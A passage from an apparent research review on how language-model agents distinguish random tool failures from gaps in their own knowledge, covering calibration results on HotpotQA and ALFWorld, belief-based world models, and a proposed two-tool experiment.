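The noisy tiles never moved, so an agent could learn during training to avoid them. Mastermind and Alchemy are stricter tests because the source of noise changes each time and the agent has only a few trials to find it. None of the tests used a deployed language model. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large models' forecasts often differ from those of a consistent learner, and that a network trained on random actions predicts less well once an agent chooses its actions deliberately.

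### When a tool is unreliable

Lin and colleagues classify 120 papers by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating it, and the stage of the agent's work. Besides noise and missing knowledge, the sources they list include unreliable tools, errors that build up from step to step, and mistakes that agents pass to one another. The source affects what the agent should do. For example, it should ask the user about an ambiguous request but search for a missing fact.

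Unreliable tools make environmental risk and model uncertainty harder to tell apart. A wrong result looks like pure noise at the moment of the call, but Lin and colleagues note that the agent can sometimes repeat the query or check another source. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent. The majority of three calls is right 90% of the time, and the majority of five is right 94% of the time. Repeating the call reduces the uncertainty about the answer, even though each new call still has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors come from an outdated database instead, all five calls will return the same wrong answer, and only another source can help.

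Agents don't always act on their doubts. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), researchers gave 14 models false tool results. On average, the models adopted 68% of the false results from web searches. They often made more tool calls when the results were false, and their reasoning sometimes expressed doubt about a result or even contained the correct answer.

Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent can forecast its own success throughout a task, but they didn't test their example of the unreliable tool. Accurate confidence in each step isn't enough for such a forecast, because the steps may depend on each other. If two steps both succeed when a fair coin lands heads and both fail when it lands tails, the right confidence for each is 50%. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the agent succeeds half the time.

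They therefore recorded the agent's forecast of final success at every step, grouped similar forecasts, and compared each group's average forecast with its actual success rate. They recommend reporting early and late steps separately, because opposite errors can cancel out, and comparing the agent with a baseline that uses only the step number. The tasks were HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching for facts in several articles, and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The table gives the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

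| Model | Task | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA, up to 6 steps | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA, up to 6 steps | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, up to 50 steps | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld, up to 50 steps | 32% | +30 | +83 |

Every model's forecasts became too optimistic late in the task, though Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. Successful runs tend to finish early, so an agent that is still working at step 45 has probably gone wrong, and the forecasts don't seem to reflect this. In ALFWorld, the step number alone gave better forecasts than Qwen did. When Qwen first took a step away from the goal, its average confidence in that action was 86%, but only 10% of those runs still succeeded. A better forecast would help an agent decide when to stop, but it wouldn't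 show whether another query could help.

### Ignorance of the present

An agent may also be unsure about the current state. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is about to change lanes with an unseen blind spot. A planner could simulate the lane change many times with a dynamics model, which the paper calls a world model. Suppose 2% of the simulations end in a crash. The risk might come from a car that is already in the blind spot, or from a car farther away that might swerve at random later. Checking the blind spot would settle only whether a car is there now, but the simulated crash rate is the same in both cases. A planner that runs only a few simulations may also miss the danger altogether, as PETS could on the windy bridge.

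Kumar and colleagues therefore let the agent query the world model directly about the current state. They wrote world models by hand for the text games ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI. Each tracks where an object could be and rules out places as the agent searches them. A separate simulation tool checks whether a proposed action is possible.

Three language models, tested in two agent designs, succeeded more often and finished faster when they could both use a simulation tool and ask about locations. In one ALFWorld task, an agent had to heat an egg. With only the simulation tool, it used up its 30 steps without looking in the garbage can, where the egg was. When it could also ask about locations, it learned that the egg could be in only seven of 25 places and finished in 20 steps.

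It's hard to say how much of the benefit came from representing uncertainty. Agents did worse with a version that only remembered what they had seen, but that version also lacked the game's rules about where objects can start. In a more informative test, some places were much likelier than others. Agents given the probabilities found objects sooner than agents given only the list of possible places, though both groups ended with similar success.

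The argument about simulation remains untested because only the locations of objects were uncertain in these games, and the simulation tool judged whether actions were possible without predicting a range of futures. A direct test would need uncertainty about both the present state, such as whether a car is already there, and future events, such as whether a car will swerve.

### A test with two tools

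A search found no 2026 experiment that offers a language-model agent both a random option and an unfamiliar one, though one may exist. Benchmarks such as *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) and *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) cover unreliable tools and noisy observations, but coping with noise is a different skill from distinguishing noise from gaps in the agent's own knowledge.

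Two tools would be enough for a simple test. Both look up customer orders, and both have a 50% chance of failing on the first call, with the same error message.

- The flaky tool fails at random half the time. Its documentation says so, and a log of 1,000 calls confirms it.
- The undocumented tool accepts order numbers in only one of two formats, and always works if the format is right. The agent knows this but doesn't know which format is right.

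The agent may make one call per order. With one order to look up, the tools are equally good. With ten orders, the flaky tool finds five on average and the undocumented tool finds 9.5, because the first call reveals the right format whether it succeeds or fails.

| Agent | With one order | With ten orders |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the two uncertainties | No preference | Picks the undocumented tool and changes the format if the first call fails |
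| Avoids whatever is unfamiliar | Picks the flaky tool | Picks the flaky tool |
| Likes whatever is unfamiliar | Picks the undocumented tool | Picks the undocumented tool |
| Treats every failure as noise | No preference | No preference, and repeats failed calls unchanged |
| Treats every failure as a puzzle | No preference | Keeps trying new formats on the flaky tool |

Choosing the undocumented tool isn't enough to show that the agent distinguishes environmental risk from model uncertainty, since it might simply like new things. If it does distinguish them, its preference for that tool should appear when there are more orders to look up. The agent could also forecast the results before it starts. It should give the first call a 50% chance of success with either tool, but the chance that a second, identical call has the same result is 50% for the flaky tool and 100% for the undocumented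 one.

A third tool could act as a stochastic trap. It fails at random half the time, but it has no documentation, and the agent doesn't know whether the format of a call matters. If identical calls produce both a success and a failure, the format can't be the whole explanation, and five identical calls produce both 94% of the time. An agent that keeps trying formats long after seeing both results has mistaken noise for a pattern it can learn.

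Researchers should score the agent's tool calls rather than its explanations. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a reasoning model's stated intention to explore was almost unrelated to how novel its choices were. The relation became positive once the model had a tool that estimated uncertainty. Researchers should also vary the order and names of the tools between runs. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that when two options were equally good, older models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, almost always tried the same one first, and early wins then reinforced that choice.

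A safety version of the test could delete the order whenever a call fails. Practice would not make the flaky tool safe, but one call on a copy of the database would reveal the right format for the undocumented tool. An agent that separates the two uncertainties should ask for the copy before it acts on a real order.
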